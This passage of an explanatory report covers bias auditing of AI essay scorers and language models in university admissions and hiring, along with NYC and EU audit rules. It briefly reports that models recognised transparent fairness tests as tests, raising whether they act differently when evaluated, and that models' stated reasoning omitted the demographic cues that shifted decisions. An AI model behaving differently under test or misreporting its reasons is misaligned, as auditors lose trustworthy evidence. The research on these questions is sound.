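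The first admissions cycle is over. In October 2026, Virginia Tech reported a first-year class of 7,495 from a record 58,052 applications, but its admissions news that month included no results from the essay reader. Espinoza had been due to present the system at a conference in April, but the summary of the session, Espinoza and Pacheco (2026), in *Admissions in the Age of AI*, contains no data. The university may have analysed the results internally, but the public still does not know how often the model and the first reader disagreed, or how either scored applicants of different races, sexes or incomes.

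### What the two-point rule can detect

The rule measures the gap between two scores. Suppose an essay deserves a score of *q*. The human reader tends to score essays from the applicant's group too high or too low by *h*, and the model does so by *m*. Each also makes a chance error, *u* for the human and *v* for the model. Then

human score = *q* + *h* + *u*

model score = *q* + *m* + *v*

gap = (*h* − *m*) + (*u* − *v*)

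The gap between the two readers' scores measures how consistent they are, but it can't reveal a bias they share. Subtracting one score from the other cancels that bias, along with the score the essay deserves. If an essay deserves an 8 and both readers give it a 7 because of the applicant's background, the gap is zero and no second person reads it.

The rule is also fairly weak against a bias in the model alone. Suppose the chance errors produce gaps that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The rule would then work like this for one group of applicants:

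| Bias against the group | Average gap | Essays sent to a second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 18% |
| Human and model both one point too low | 0 points | 18% |
| Model alone one point too low | 1 point | 28% |
| Model alone two points too low | 2 points | 50% |

Even with a two-point bias in the model, half of the group's essays would get no second human reading. But the university could still learn a lot by comparing how often each group's essays get one. If it sent 28% of one group's essays to a second person and 18% of another's, the model and the readers would probably be treating the groups differently. The average difference between the model's scores and the readers', keeping the sign, would show whether the model or the readers scored a group lower, though not which was right. Virginia Tech can calculate both figures from its existing scores and applicants' demographic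 data.

Lowering the threshold from four points to two makes the check stricter. With the same spread of gaps, a four-point threshold would send fewer than 1% of essays to another reader. But the model scores every essay, so a bias in it would affect the whole applicant pool. Virginia Tech had about 200 readers, so under the old system each scored about 2,300 essays on average. A reader with an unusual dislike of some style of writing could affect only those essays, and a second person also scored each one.

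Researchers can test how well an essay-scoring model agrees with human scorers and, separately, whether its scores differ between groups. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) examined a language model trained to score persuasive essays by school students. The model agreed strongly with human scorers, but the researchers still compared its scores by gender, ethnicity and whether students were learning English.

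### What an essay reveals about its writer

The reader and the model can share a bias even if neither knows the applicant's name, because the essay itself contains clues about the applicant. Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues (2020), in *AI and Holistic Review*, tested how much a computer could infer from 283,676 essays by 93,136 applicants to a selective American public university system. All the applicants identified as Latinx, so differences in language between ethnic groups could not explain the results.

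The researchers trained three kinds of model to predict whether the writer was male or female, and whether their reported household income was above or below the median of about $43,000. They left out reported incomes under $10,000, many of which looked like mistakes. They measured accuracy by cross-validation, as Upstart's auditors did, splitting the essays into five parts.

| | Always guessing the commoner category | Simple word-frequency model | Best model |
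|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58% correct | up to 73% | up to 80% |
| Income above or below the median | 50% correct | up to 65% | up to 69% |

Much of the information was in the subjects applicants chose. Women used the word "softball" about 41 times as often as men, while men used "baseball" about 15 times as often as women. Applicants with below-median incomes used "undocumented" 6.5 times as often as the others and "rent" 5.6 times as often. Those with higher incomes were about seven times as likely to use "scouting" or "Switzerland".

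These results show that removing names would not make scoring blind to gender or income. They do not show that anyone scored the essays unfairly, because Alvero and colleagues did not study scores. A scoring model could disadvantage poorer applicants without working out their income, just by giving more credit for leading a scout troop than for helping to pay the rent. A human reader could easily have the same preference, and a model trained on that reader's scores would probably learn it.

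### A model that scored groups almost equally

Such a bias is not inevitable. Hickman was also among the authors of Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, which provides much more evidence than Virginia Tech has published about its own model. The researchers had 309,594 applications from 2008 and 2009, each with a description of up to 150 words of an activity or job. They proceeded as follows:

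1. They chose seven personal qualities, such as leadership, perseverance and prosocial purpose (wanting to help others).
2. Five trained research assistants and 36 admissions officers marked whether each quality was present in a sample of 3,131 essays.
3. The researchers used these judgements to train a separate version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, for each quality and each type of rater.
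4. They compared the models' scores with human ratings, overall and by demographic group.
5. They scored the other 306,463 essays and checked whether the scores predicted graduation within six years.

The scores differed little between groups. On the large set of essays, the average standardised difference was 0.05 for models trained on the research assistants' ratings and 0.06 for those trained on the officers' ratings, compared with 0.38 for admission-test scores. Agreement with the human raters was also similar across groups. For example, the average correlation for models trained on the research assistants' ratings was 0.74 for women and 0.73 for men.

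The largest exception was prosocial purpose, on which women scored 0.26 to 0.28 standard deviations higher than men in the hand-marked sample. The human raters also rated women higher. Lira and colleagues cite other research that finds women more prosocial on average, so the difference may be real. But the agreement between humans and models doesn't prove that it is, because both sets of scores could reflect the same stereotype.

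The models' ratings correlated more strongly with admissions officers' ratings (0.60 on average) than two officers' ratings did with each other (0.28). This is probably because a model trained on many people's ratings averages out their individual quirks. It keeps whatever the raters have in common, including any prejudice.

The research assistants agreed with one another far more than the officers did, but models trained on the officers' ratings predicted graduation slightly better. This weakens Espinoza's argument, reported by Gecker, that the AI is consistent while people get tired. Consistency is only one part of a good score, though it does protect applicants from a reader's bad day.

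It is unclear how far these results apply to Virginia Tech, because its model scores different essays against a different rubric. Two earlier studies that Lira and colleagues discuss found that the content and style of longer application essays were related to family income or parents' education. Lira and colleagues suggest that personal qualities are spread more evenly across groups than essay topics or vocabulary. If so, the fairness of a scoring model depends heavily on what its rubric rewards, so a university has to test its own model.

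### How to find an error that readers and model share

Comparing average scores by group is the natural first step but is not enough. A gap may reflect real differences in the essays, and equal averages may hide an error if one group wrote better essays but was marked too low. The university also needs a measure of essay quality that is independent of the same readers and of any model trained on their scores.

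One option is to have a separate panel score a random sample again. Suppose the university takes 100 essays from each of two groups, including essays on which the model and the first reader agreed. Three trained people from outside the admissions office score each essay without seeing the earlier marks. The university then subtracts the panel's average from the original score. If these differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for comparing the groups is

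2 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.28 points

A one-point error against one group would be about 3.5 standard errors, so the panel would very probably detect it. At two minutes each, the readings would take 20 hours, compared with the 8,000 hours Espinoza hoped to save.

The sample has to include essays on which the original scores agreed, because those never go to anyone else under the two-point rule. The panel could also share the readers' bias. Detailed definitions, training and panelists with varied backgrounds should help, but they don't guarantee a correct score. Paired tests with invented applicants can detect some biases without anyone deciding what score an essay deserves.

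Another option is to compare the scores with how students do later. If members of one group graduate more often than others with the same essay score, the scores may be too low for that group. But essays predict graduation only weakly. In Lira and colleagues' data, a leadership score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 13% higher odds of graduating. If one group's scores were half a standard deviation too low, its members would graduate only about one percentage point more often than others with the same score.

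The university could not detect a difference that small in one class of 7,500 students, 1,500 of them from the affected group, because the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points. It would need roughly five classes, and would have to wait years for each to graduate. Differences in students' ability to pay for college could also hide the effect. First-year grades would arrive sooner, but they too exist only for students who enrolled. Rescoring a sample is therefore the more practical way to check for an error that could affect next year's applicants.

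### Essay and transcript scores at North Carolina

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has used an essay-scoring program for longer than Virginia Tech has, and for a narrower task. According to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025), the university has used Measurement Incorporated's Project Essay Grade since 2019. The contract was worth up to almost $200,000 in total. The program scores the quality of each essay's writing from one to four. The score is only one input for a human evaluator, who reads the whole application and can override the score.

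The company developed the program's scoring model in pilot studies in 2018 and 2019. In the first, it rescored essays the admissions office had already marked, and the university supplied scores from its strongest evaluators as training data. Citing the company's Corey Palermo, The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025) reports that the program predicts an essay's human score from its features, much as GRADE predicted the committee's decision from an application's features. The university said its reviewers could use the result to validate their own scoring. As at Virginia Tech, agreement between the program and reviewers could not reveal a bias the program had learned from the evaluators.

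Scores could plausibly differ between groups because of the features they reflect. The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025) lists word choice, sentence structure, vocabulary, grammar, punctuation and length among these features. Applicants who learned English later, or attended schools that taught little formal writing, may do worse on them regardless of their essays' content. The company receives the essays without identifying information, so the program cannot use names, but differences in the writing remain.

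Huang and Wilson (2025) found some evidence of such a problem. They compared Project Essay Grade with three general-purpose language models on 541 essays by American third and fourth graders, aged about eight to ten. Project Essay Grade produced larger disparities for pupils learning English than the language models did, though the language models also produced some. Huang works for Measurement Incorporated, so the company's commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result. However, young children's essays are very different from college applications, and North Carolina appears to have published no comparison of its own scores by group.

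Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrollment, said she did not think the score alone would ever decide an application. It could still matter for applicants near the borderline. In January 2023, the admissions office had to change about 1,325 provisional decisions to meet its targets, including moving 700 North Carolina residents from the admit pool to the waitlist or rejection. Staff presentations told readers to pay attention to the computer-generated score, along with extracurricular activities and personal qualities, when choosing whom to move. An auditor should start with those decisions, comparing how often each group's decisions were reversed and checking how much of any difference the essay score explains.

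The university now also uses AI to provide data points about school transcripts, though the statement Gecker quotes does not specify which ones or how readers use them. From the 2026–27 cycle, the university no longer asks applicants for two short answers, according to College Transitions' *2026-27 UNC Chapel Hill Supplemental Essays* (2026). It still requires the main Common Application essay, which it says its AI programs analyse.

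### Newer models and AI-assisted essays

In early 2025, North Carolina was still using the scoring model from 2019, although chatbots had since become widely available. A model's age matters because both scoring software and applicants' essays have changed.

Older programs score features that their developers choose, such as sentence length. Generative models, which can also write text, require developers to choose far fewer features, as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), researchers at the testing organisation ETS, note in a proposal for validating them. An auditor therefore cannot just read a list of features and has to rely more on testing the scores. Newer models also understand context much better. The RoBERTa model that Lira and colleagues trained gave an extremely high score for prosocial purpose to a sentence about donating heroin to a children's shelter, a mistake that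 a current model would be much less likely to make. Better understanding of context probably also lets newer models infer more about a writer than the models of 2020 could. The accuracy that Alvero and colleagues measured is therefore best read as a minimum, especially as they tested essays one at a time and Virginia Tech has four from each applicant.

Applicants can ask a chatbot to draft or polish their essays. This may remove some differences in grammar between groups, but polishing an essay about paying the rent does not change its subject. The benefits may also be unequal. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) examined application essays over several years and estimated how much applicants had used language models. Greater estimated use was associated with a larger fall in the predicted chance of admission for applicants of lower socioeconomic status than for those of higher status,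 even after the researchers accounted for academic credentials and features of writing style. These estimates do not prove that using a chatbot caused the fall, but they give universities a reason to repeat their tests on recent essays, because a model that treated groups equally before chatbots might not do so now.

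## Experiments that give language models invented applicants

Most of the public evidence on how language models treat applicants comes from experiments with invented applicants, because universities have published so little about their own tools. Researchers can send a model thousands of invented applications without affecting anyone's chances. Results differ on which groups the models favour, partly because researchers have tested different models and asked different questions.

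### How a paired test works

A paired test of a language model usually goes like this:

1. The researchers write applicant profiles or adapt existing ones.
2. They make two versions of each profile that differ in one detail, such as a name common in one ethnic group.
3. They send each version to the model in a separate request, with the same instructions, and record the decision. A model's answers can vary at random, so they either repeat each request or turn the randomness down as far as it will go.
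4. They do this for hundreds or thousands of profiles and compare the decisions within each pair.

For groups A and B, the measure of effect is

gap = (pairs where the model selects only A − pairs where it selects only B) ÷ all pairs

Pairs in which the model selects both applicants or neither add nothing to the gap. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of job applications. One application in each pair had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model chose only the White-named candidate for an interview in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly, and the test for chance is

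*z* = (953 − 443) ÷ √(953 + 443) = 13.6

This is far above the usual threshold of 1.96, although the model treated the two candidates alike in 94% of pairs.

### An audit of college admission decisions

The largest experiment on admissions tested the effects of poverty. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), from the University of Maryland and the University of Southern California, asked four small open models to admit or reject 30,000 invented applicants. They gave each applicant a family income, then used published statistics from the College Board and the Common App, a shared application platform, to add plausible grades, SAT scores and activities. Each profile also listed the applicant's ZIP code and type of high school, whether they qualified for an application fee waiver, and whether they were the first in their family to attend college (first-generation).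 The profiles did not include essays.

Each model played a member of the admissions committee at 60 real colleges. The researchers sent 4.8 million requests for a decision alone and about 240,000 that also asked for a short explanation.

The profiles were not matched pairs, because richer applicants had better results on average, as they do in reality. The researchers therefore used regression to estimate the effect of each item among applicants in the same fifth of academic performance, and reported the effects as odds ratios. The odds of admission are the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection, so an applicant with a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 2.25 would raise that chance to 36%, and one of 10.3 would raise it to 72%.

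| Odds ratio for admission | Gemma 2 | Mistral | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation, decision only | 1.89 | 5.75 | 10.30 |
| First-generation, with explanation | 1.38 | 3.54 | 7.22 |
| Fee waiver, decision only | 2.25 | 2.04 | 1.86 |
| Fee waiver, with explanation | 3.67 | 1.70 | 2.10 |
| One fifth higher in performance, decision only | 2.73 | 2.94 | 2.45 |

Three of the four models favoured applicants with these signs of disadvantage. For Qwen, being a first-generation student raised an applicant's chance of admission more than moving up two quintiles in academic performance. The fourth model, Llama 3.1, rejected almost everyone when asked only for a decision. When it also had to give an explanation, it admitted applicants at more plausible rates and showed the same preferences as the others.

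Nghiem and colleagues conclude that asking for explanations amplified the preference for poorer applicants, but their figures only partly support this. The first-generation effect shrank in all three models, while the fee-waiver effect grew in two. The decisions that changed are better evidence. Except in Gemma, asking for an explanation tended to turn rejections into admissions more often for poorer applicants, and admissions into rejections more often for richer ones.

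### Bias or context

Many American colleges would want some of this. Holistic review considers the circumstances in which applicants earned their grades, and neither Title VI nor Title IX covers income. A college could reasonably see a preference for first-generation applicants as carrying out its own policy.

That reading is hard to accept because most of the colleges in the sample that published their criteria rated grades as very important and first-generation status only as something they considered. The models' preference also varied widely, with odds ratios from 1.89 to 10.30 under the same instructions, so a college's admissions policy would depend on which model it chose.

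The models also treated a lack of hardship as a fault. Nghiem and colleagues used another language model to classify 60,000 of the explanations. By that classification, about 46% of the explanations for applicants who were not first-generation counted this against them. They point out that penalising strong applicants for a lack of hardship departs from the guidelines for holistic review. Yet the models slightly favoured applicants from richer ZIP codes, which suggests that they responded more to explicit labels of disadvantage than to an applicant's circumstances as a whole.

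Whether the preference counts as bias therefore depends largely on whether the college chose it. A college that wants to consider hardship can decide how much it should count, write that into its rules, and test whether the tool follows them.

### Lower expectations and lower marks

In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), six models acting as school counsellors put poorer students at a disadvantage. The study used 900 short descriptions of American school pupils, each in 15 versions. One version used the neutral word "student", and the other 14 used labels such as "low-income student". Each model answered three questions about every version on a four-point scale, giving 243,000 responses in total.

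The largest differences were by social class. When the description contained little besides the label, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points below those of the unlabelled student, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points above. The gap in advice about college was similar.

The models answered different kinds of questions in this study and the admissions audit, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Deciding whom to admit invites a judgement about what an applicant deserves. One of the counselling questions was whether a pupil was heading for the service industry or a professional career. That calls for a forecast, which a model may base on what usually happens to poorer pupils. A counsellor who passed that forecast on could help make it come true.

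Labels had less effect when the model had more information. On average, a label moved the rating by 0.19 points when the description was vague, and by 0.07 when it included concrete figures such as grades and attendance. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) similarly reports little or no average bias between groups when models compared candidates with a clear job description. Tests with very thin profiles may therefore exaggerate the bias that full applications would produce. But one of the counselling models, DeepSeek Reasoner, was as biased with concrete figures as without them.

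Writing style can affect a model's grades even when no label is present. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 good answers to questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each one with grammatical errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models graded all the versions out of 10 after being told explicitly to ignore style.

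| Average marks lost on essays | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Style made almost no difference in mathematics and programming, where a model can check whether the answer is right. The essay results come from only 20 essays. The researchers wrote every version themselves, and slang may have made some arguments less precise as well as less formal. Even so, the penalty for non-native phrasing is large enough that a university should test whether an instruction to ignore style works before relying on it.

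### Differences between models and versions

Gao and colleagues ran their hiring test on 14 models released between 2023 and 2026, and the direction of the gap changed. OpenAI's models show this most clearly:

| Model | Released | Gap in favour of White names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |

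All the newer models either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B favoured them most, by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues think that changes in how developers train models to behave explain the reversal. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, so they cannot say how typical it was of models at the time.

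The same model can favor different groups in different tasks. *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (2025) describes a test in which models chose which of two pupils should receive a mathematics award. The pupils had the same total score but had answered different questions correctly. Each pupil was given each set of answers equally often and was listed first equally often, so neither the answers nor the order could explain a consistent preference. When GPT-3.5 made a choice, it picked the pupil with the Black-associated name 66.5% of the time, the opposite of its preference in the hiring test. GPT-4 declined to choose in most cases. When it did choose, it picked that pupil 51.3% of the time, which is not significantly different from half.

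Models released at around the same time can differ just as much. In the counselling study, GPT-5.2 showed a significant overall difference for only one of the 14 labels, working-class, while Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between rich and poor pupils. A university that audits one model therefore learns little about another and will need to test again after a model change.

An audit cannot rely on the reasons a model gives for its decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,500 invented university applications and asked for decisions with reasoning. Four models were more likely to admit an applicant when a name or other detail suggested minority ethnicity, and three were more likely to when the applicant was female. The effects were about 3 to 6 percentage points. The models rarely cited ethnicity or sex as a reason, so someone who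 checked only the written reasoning would probably have missed these effects.

### How the design of a test changes its result

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) suspected that contradictory findings came partly from the format of the tests. He gave 14 models requests for help with medical bills, rent or education costs. The models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking requests side by side. When the models divided $10,000 among several claimants, the racial gap was $36 if the requests were identical except for the names, and $121 if the requests also differed in other ways that disguised the comparison.

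In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurred in hiring, lending and medical triage (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*). They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they submitted 12 applications under 40 different names each. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked them in groups of four.

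The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups and three formats in each of the three fields. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the reversal did not appear.

The order of the applications did seem to matter. Being listed first in a group of four gave an applicant an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the estimates are too uncertain to say which is larger. Rozado (2026) also found that the order of candidates affected models' choices. Shuffling the files easily removes the effect, but a university that submitted them alphabetically could give some surnames an advantage, and surnames are often a proxy for ethnicity.

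Vohra and Ravikiran also showed the models the earlier requests and asked what the requests were for. One version of the question listed possible answers, including a test of fairness, and another let the models answer in their own words.

| What the model had ranked | Called a bias test, from a list | Called a bias test, in own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names from different races | 100% | 89% |
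| Identical applications, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Varied applications, names from different races | 70% | 2% |
| Varied applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The models nearly always identified the transparent tests. But they were just as likely to say they were being tested when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the identical text probably gave the tests away, not the names. In the bottom two rows, the models chose "fairness test" equally often when the names did not vary by race, which shows that the list itself prompted many of the answers.

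In every transparent ranking, the models gave all four candidates the same rank, as the instructions allowed. Equal ranks are a sensible answer for identical applications, so the experiment cannot show whether the models were hiding a preference because they knew they were being tested. The equal ranks also don't show how the models would rank applicants who differ, as real applicants do.

A mistake in the test can also look like bias. In one part of the hiring experiment, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black-named candidates by about a third of a point relative to White-named ones. Vohra and Ravikiran traced this to their own schedule, which had put more of the Black names on weaker applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

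### What a null result leaves open

The September study could rule out smaller effects in hiring than in lending or triage. After collecting extra hiring data, the researchers could exclude a ranking penalty for Black-named candidates of more than 0.052 places, which is below the largest penalty in Lukk's study, 0.067 places. The test could reliably detect only penalties of at least 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's in either setting. Black-named job candidates also received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that was significant before the correction but not after it.

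Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to check that their method could detect them. They measured an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell one of 0.10 from zero. Any auditor who reports finding no disparity should run the same check, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether the tool is fair or the test was too weak to detect a disparity.

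Small audits are especially likely to find nothing. An auditor would need about 1,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's. With 200 pairs, the auditor would typically see about 12 split decisions, perhaps eight in favour of one group and four in favour of the other, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance (*z* = 1.2). *Bias in the Tails* (2026) adds that small tests may miss effects that are rare but serious for the people concerned.

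Like Ofqual's group averages, an average gap of zero can hide effects on individuals that cancel out. In Gao and colleagues' test, every newer model, including those with no significant average gap, gave the two candidates different decisions in at least 547 pairs. Some of these differences may have been random, which repeating the requests would reveal.

The September result also doesn't refute the preferences that Arcuschin and colleagues found in university admissions. They tested older models that wrote out their reasoning, while most of the models in the September study answered without it. Their study also used 1,500 different applications for admissions alone, while the September study used 36 across three fields. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

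### From invented applicants to an admissions office

An experiment with invented applicants tests a model under one set of instructions. In a university's system, the instructions, scoring rubric, admission threshold and staff who read the scores can all change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advertisement affected which racial groups open-weight models favoured. A university's description of its ideal student might have a similar effect.

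The bias a test measures can also depend on how it signals group membership. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research by Tonneau and colleagues, covering 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed both the size and direction of the measured bias. A test that varies only names may therefore miss bias triggered by an applicant's dialect or by an essay about moving to a new country.

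Universities can get closer to real conditions by altering real applications. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) did this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict admissions officers' scores from a numerical summary of each application's text. They then used language models to make a male and a female version of every application, changing names, pronouns and references to organisations such as fraternities. On a scale from 4 to 20, the statistical model scored the male versions an average of 0.67 points lower than the female versions.

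The admissions officers had probably not favoured women, since a model given more detail about academic records showed almost no gap. The first model apparently lacked information that was relevant to the scores and correlated with gender, so it used gender as a substitute. A failed paired test shows that a tool responds to gender, but not that the people whose decisions it learned from did.

As in the earlier study of application essays, removing the obvious clues did not hide gender. After the researchers neutralised names, pronouns and similar details, a model could still identify the woman in a randomly chosen pair of one man and one woman about 81% of the time.

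Even paired tests on real applications would miss most disparate impact. In an example from Isley and colleagues, women do more public service than men, and a model trained on past selectors' scores learns to undervalue that service. Swapping "she" for "he" would not change the model's score, so the university would also have to compare the results of the women and men who applied.

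## Rules that require an audit once, every year or throughout use

Universities can keep their test results private partly because few laws require them to test. New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023. The law does not cover admissions, but it provides the best evidence of what happens when audits are required. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require checks on admissions software before and throughout its use. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required yearly reviews of tools used in educational decisions, then repealed it before it took effect.

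### The yearly calculation in New York

Local Law 144 applies to software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer can use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor compares scoring rates:

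scoring rate = group members who score above the median ÷ all group members scored

The median is the middle score among all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. An invented example with 200 applicants shows the problem:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
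|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Above the median | 54 | 46 | 0.85 |
| In the top 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, it selects group B at a third of group A's rate. A selective university's cut-off is also far above the median, so this measure would work poorly for admissions.

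The calculation can also make a fair tool look biased, because it compares every group with whichever group did best. Suppose a tool gives applicants from seven ethnic groups the same 50% probability of selection, and each group has 50 applicants. Chance alone will typically put the highest group's selection rate near 60% and the lowest near 40%, a ratio of about 0.68. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports one auditor's view that choosing the comparison group after seeing the data made the test statistically invalid. The city does not require a significance test that would catch this.

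Auditors have a lot of freedom in other respects. They can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, pool data from several employers, and use invented test data if there are too few real records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. That choice would have mattered greatly at DUO, where most of the disparity arose after the scoring.

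### How employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A tool meets the city's definition if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. If the same definition applied to universities, North Carolina could argue that its essay score was only one input among many, and Virginia Tech that its model's score counted no more than the human reader's.

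The technical definition is also narrow, covering only tools in which the computer sets the weight of each input. Groves and colleagues note that this excludes models with weights set by hand, even if those weights are intentionally discriminatory. DUO's points table would have been exempt, and so would the St George's program if Franglen set its weights himself. Software that only searches for potential candidates or invites them to apply is exempt too.

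While the city was drafting its rules, civil society groups often asked it to drop the "substantially assist" condition, warning that employers would use it to exempt themselves, according to Groves and colleagues' review of 46 public comments. Industry groups wanted to keep the condition, and the city kept it.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured how employers responded to the rule. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and contacted the employers. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

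The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools were exempt. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing how each employer uses its software.

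### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits up to November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They had 25 reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13, although an employer that still used the tool needed a new audit every year. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the year before. Employers also replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, which erased the record of earlier results.

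More than half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, while only nine of the 386 ratios (2.3%) in Wright and colleagues' earlier study were that low. Both findings can be true because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, a report with 30 of them would have a roughly even chance of containing at least one. Neither figure measures the share of biased tools, because some low ratios probably reflect chance in small groups.

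Missing data makes the ratios harder still to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each result. If *s* members of a group are known to have been selected out of *n* known applicants, and *x* other applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

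Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 36% and the ratio 0.72. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.12. Across the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, because the missing applicants would all have to belong to one group. If the missing applicants are instead assumed to resemble the known ones, the figure falls to 28%.

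Some audits contained hardly any evidence. One used a random number generator to create applicants' scores, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Several employers published results so similar that they probably came from the same pooled data. Readers therefore could not tell how the tool performed at any one employer.

### No penalty for a bad result

Under Local Law 144, an employer that skips the audit faces a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but one whose audit reveals a large disparity does not have to change anything. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, so publishing a poor result can be riskier than publishing nothing, because it gives a plaintiff or a federal agency evidence. Several auditors said that clients had paid for a legally required audit and then not published it. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had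 removed a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

Selective publication could make tools look much fairer than they are. Suppose half of 100 tools pass the four-fifths rule. If employers publish 80% of the passing audits and 20% of the failing ones, the public will see 40 passes and 10 failures. The actual effect is unknown, but Gerchick and colleagues found many low ratios, so employers did not hide every poor result.

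The city did little to check. It reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

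Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year. But it declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints, citing limited resources, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This lack of evidence is weak reassurance because the department relies on complaints, and a rejected applicant has little chance of knowing that an unaudited tool was involved.

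### What the EU AI Act will require in admissions

The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to determine admission to education at any level. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A university that buys an essay scorer is the deployer, while one that builds its own, as Virginia Tech did, would be both. The main duties for detecting discrimination are:

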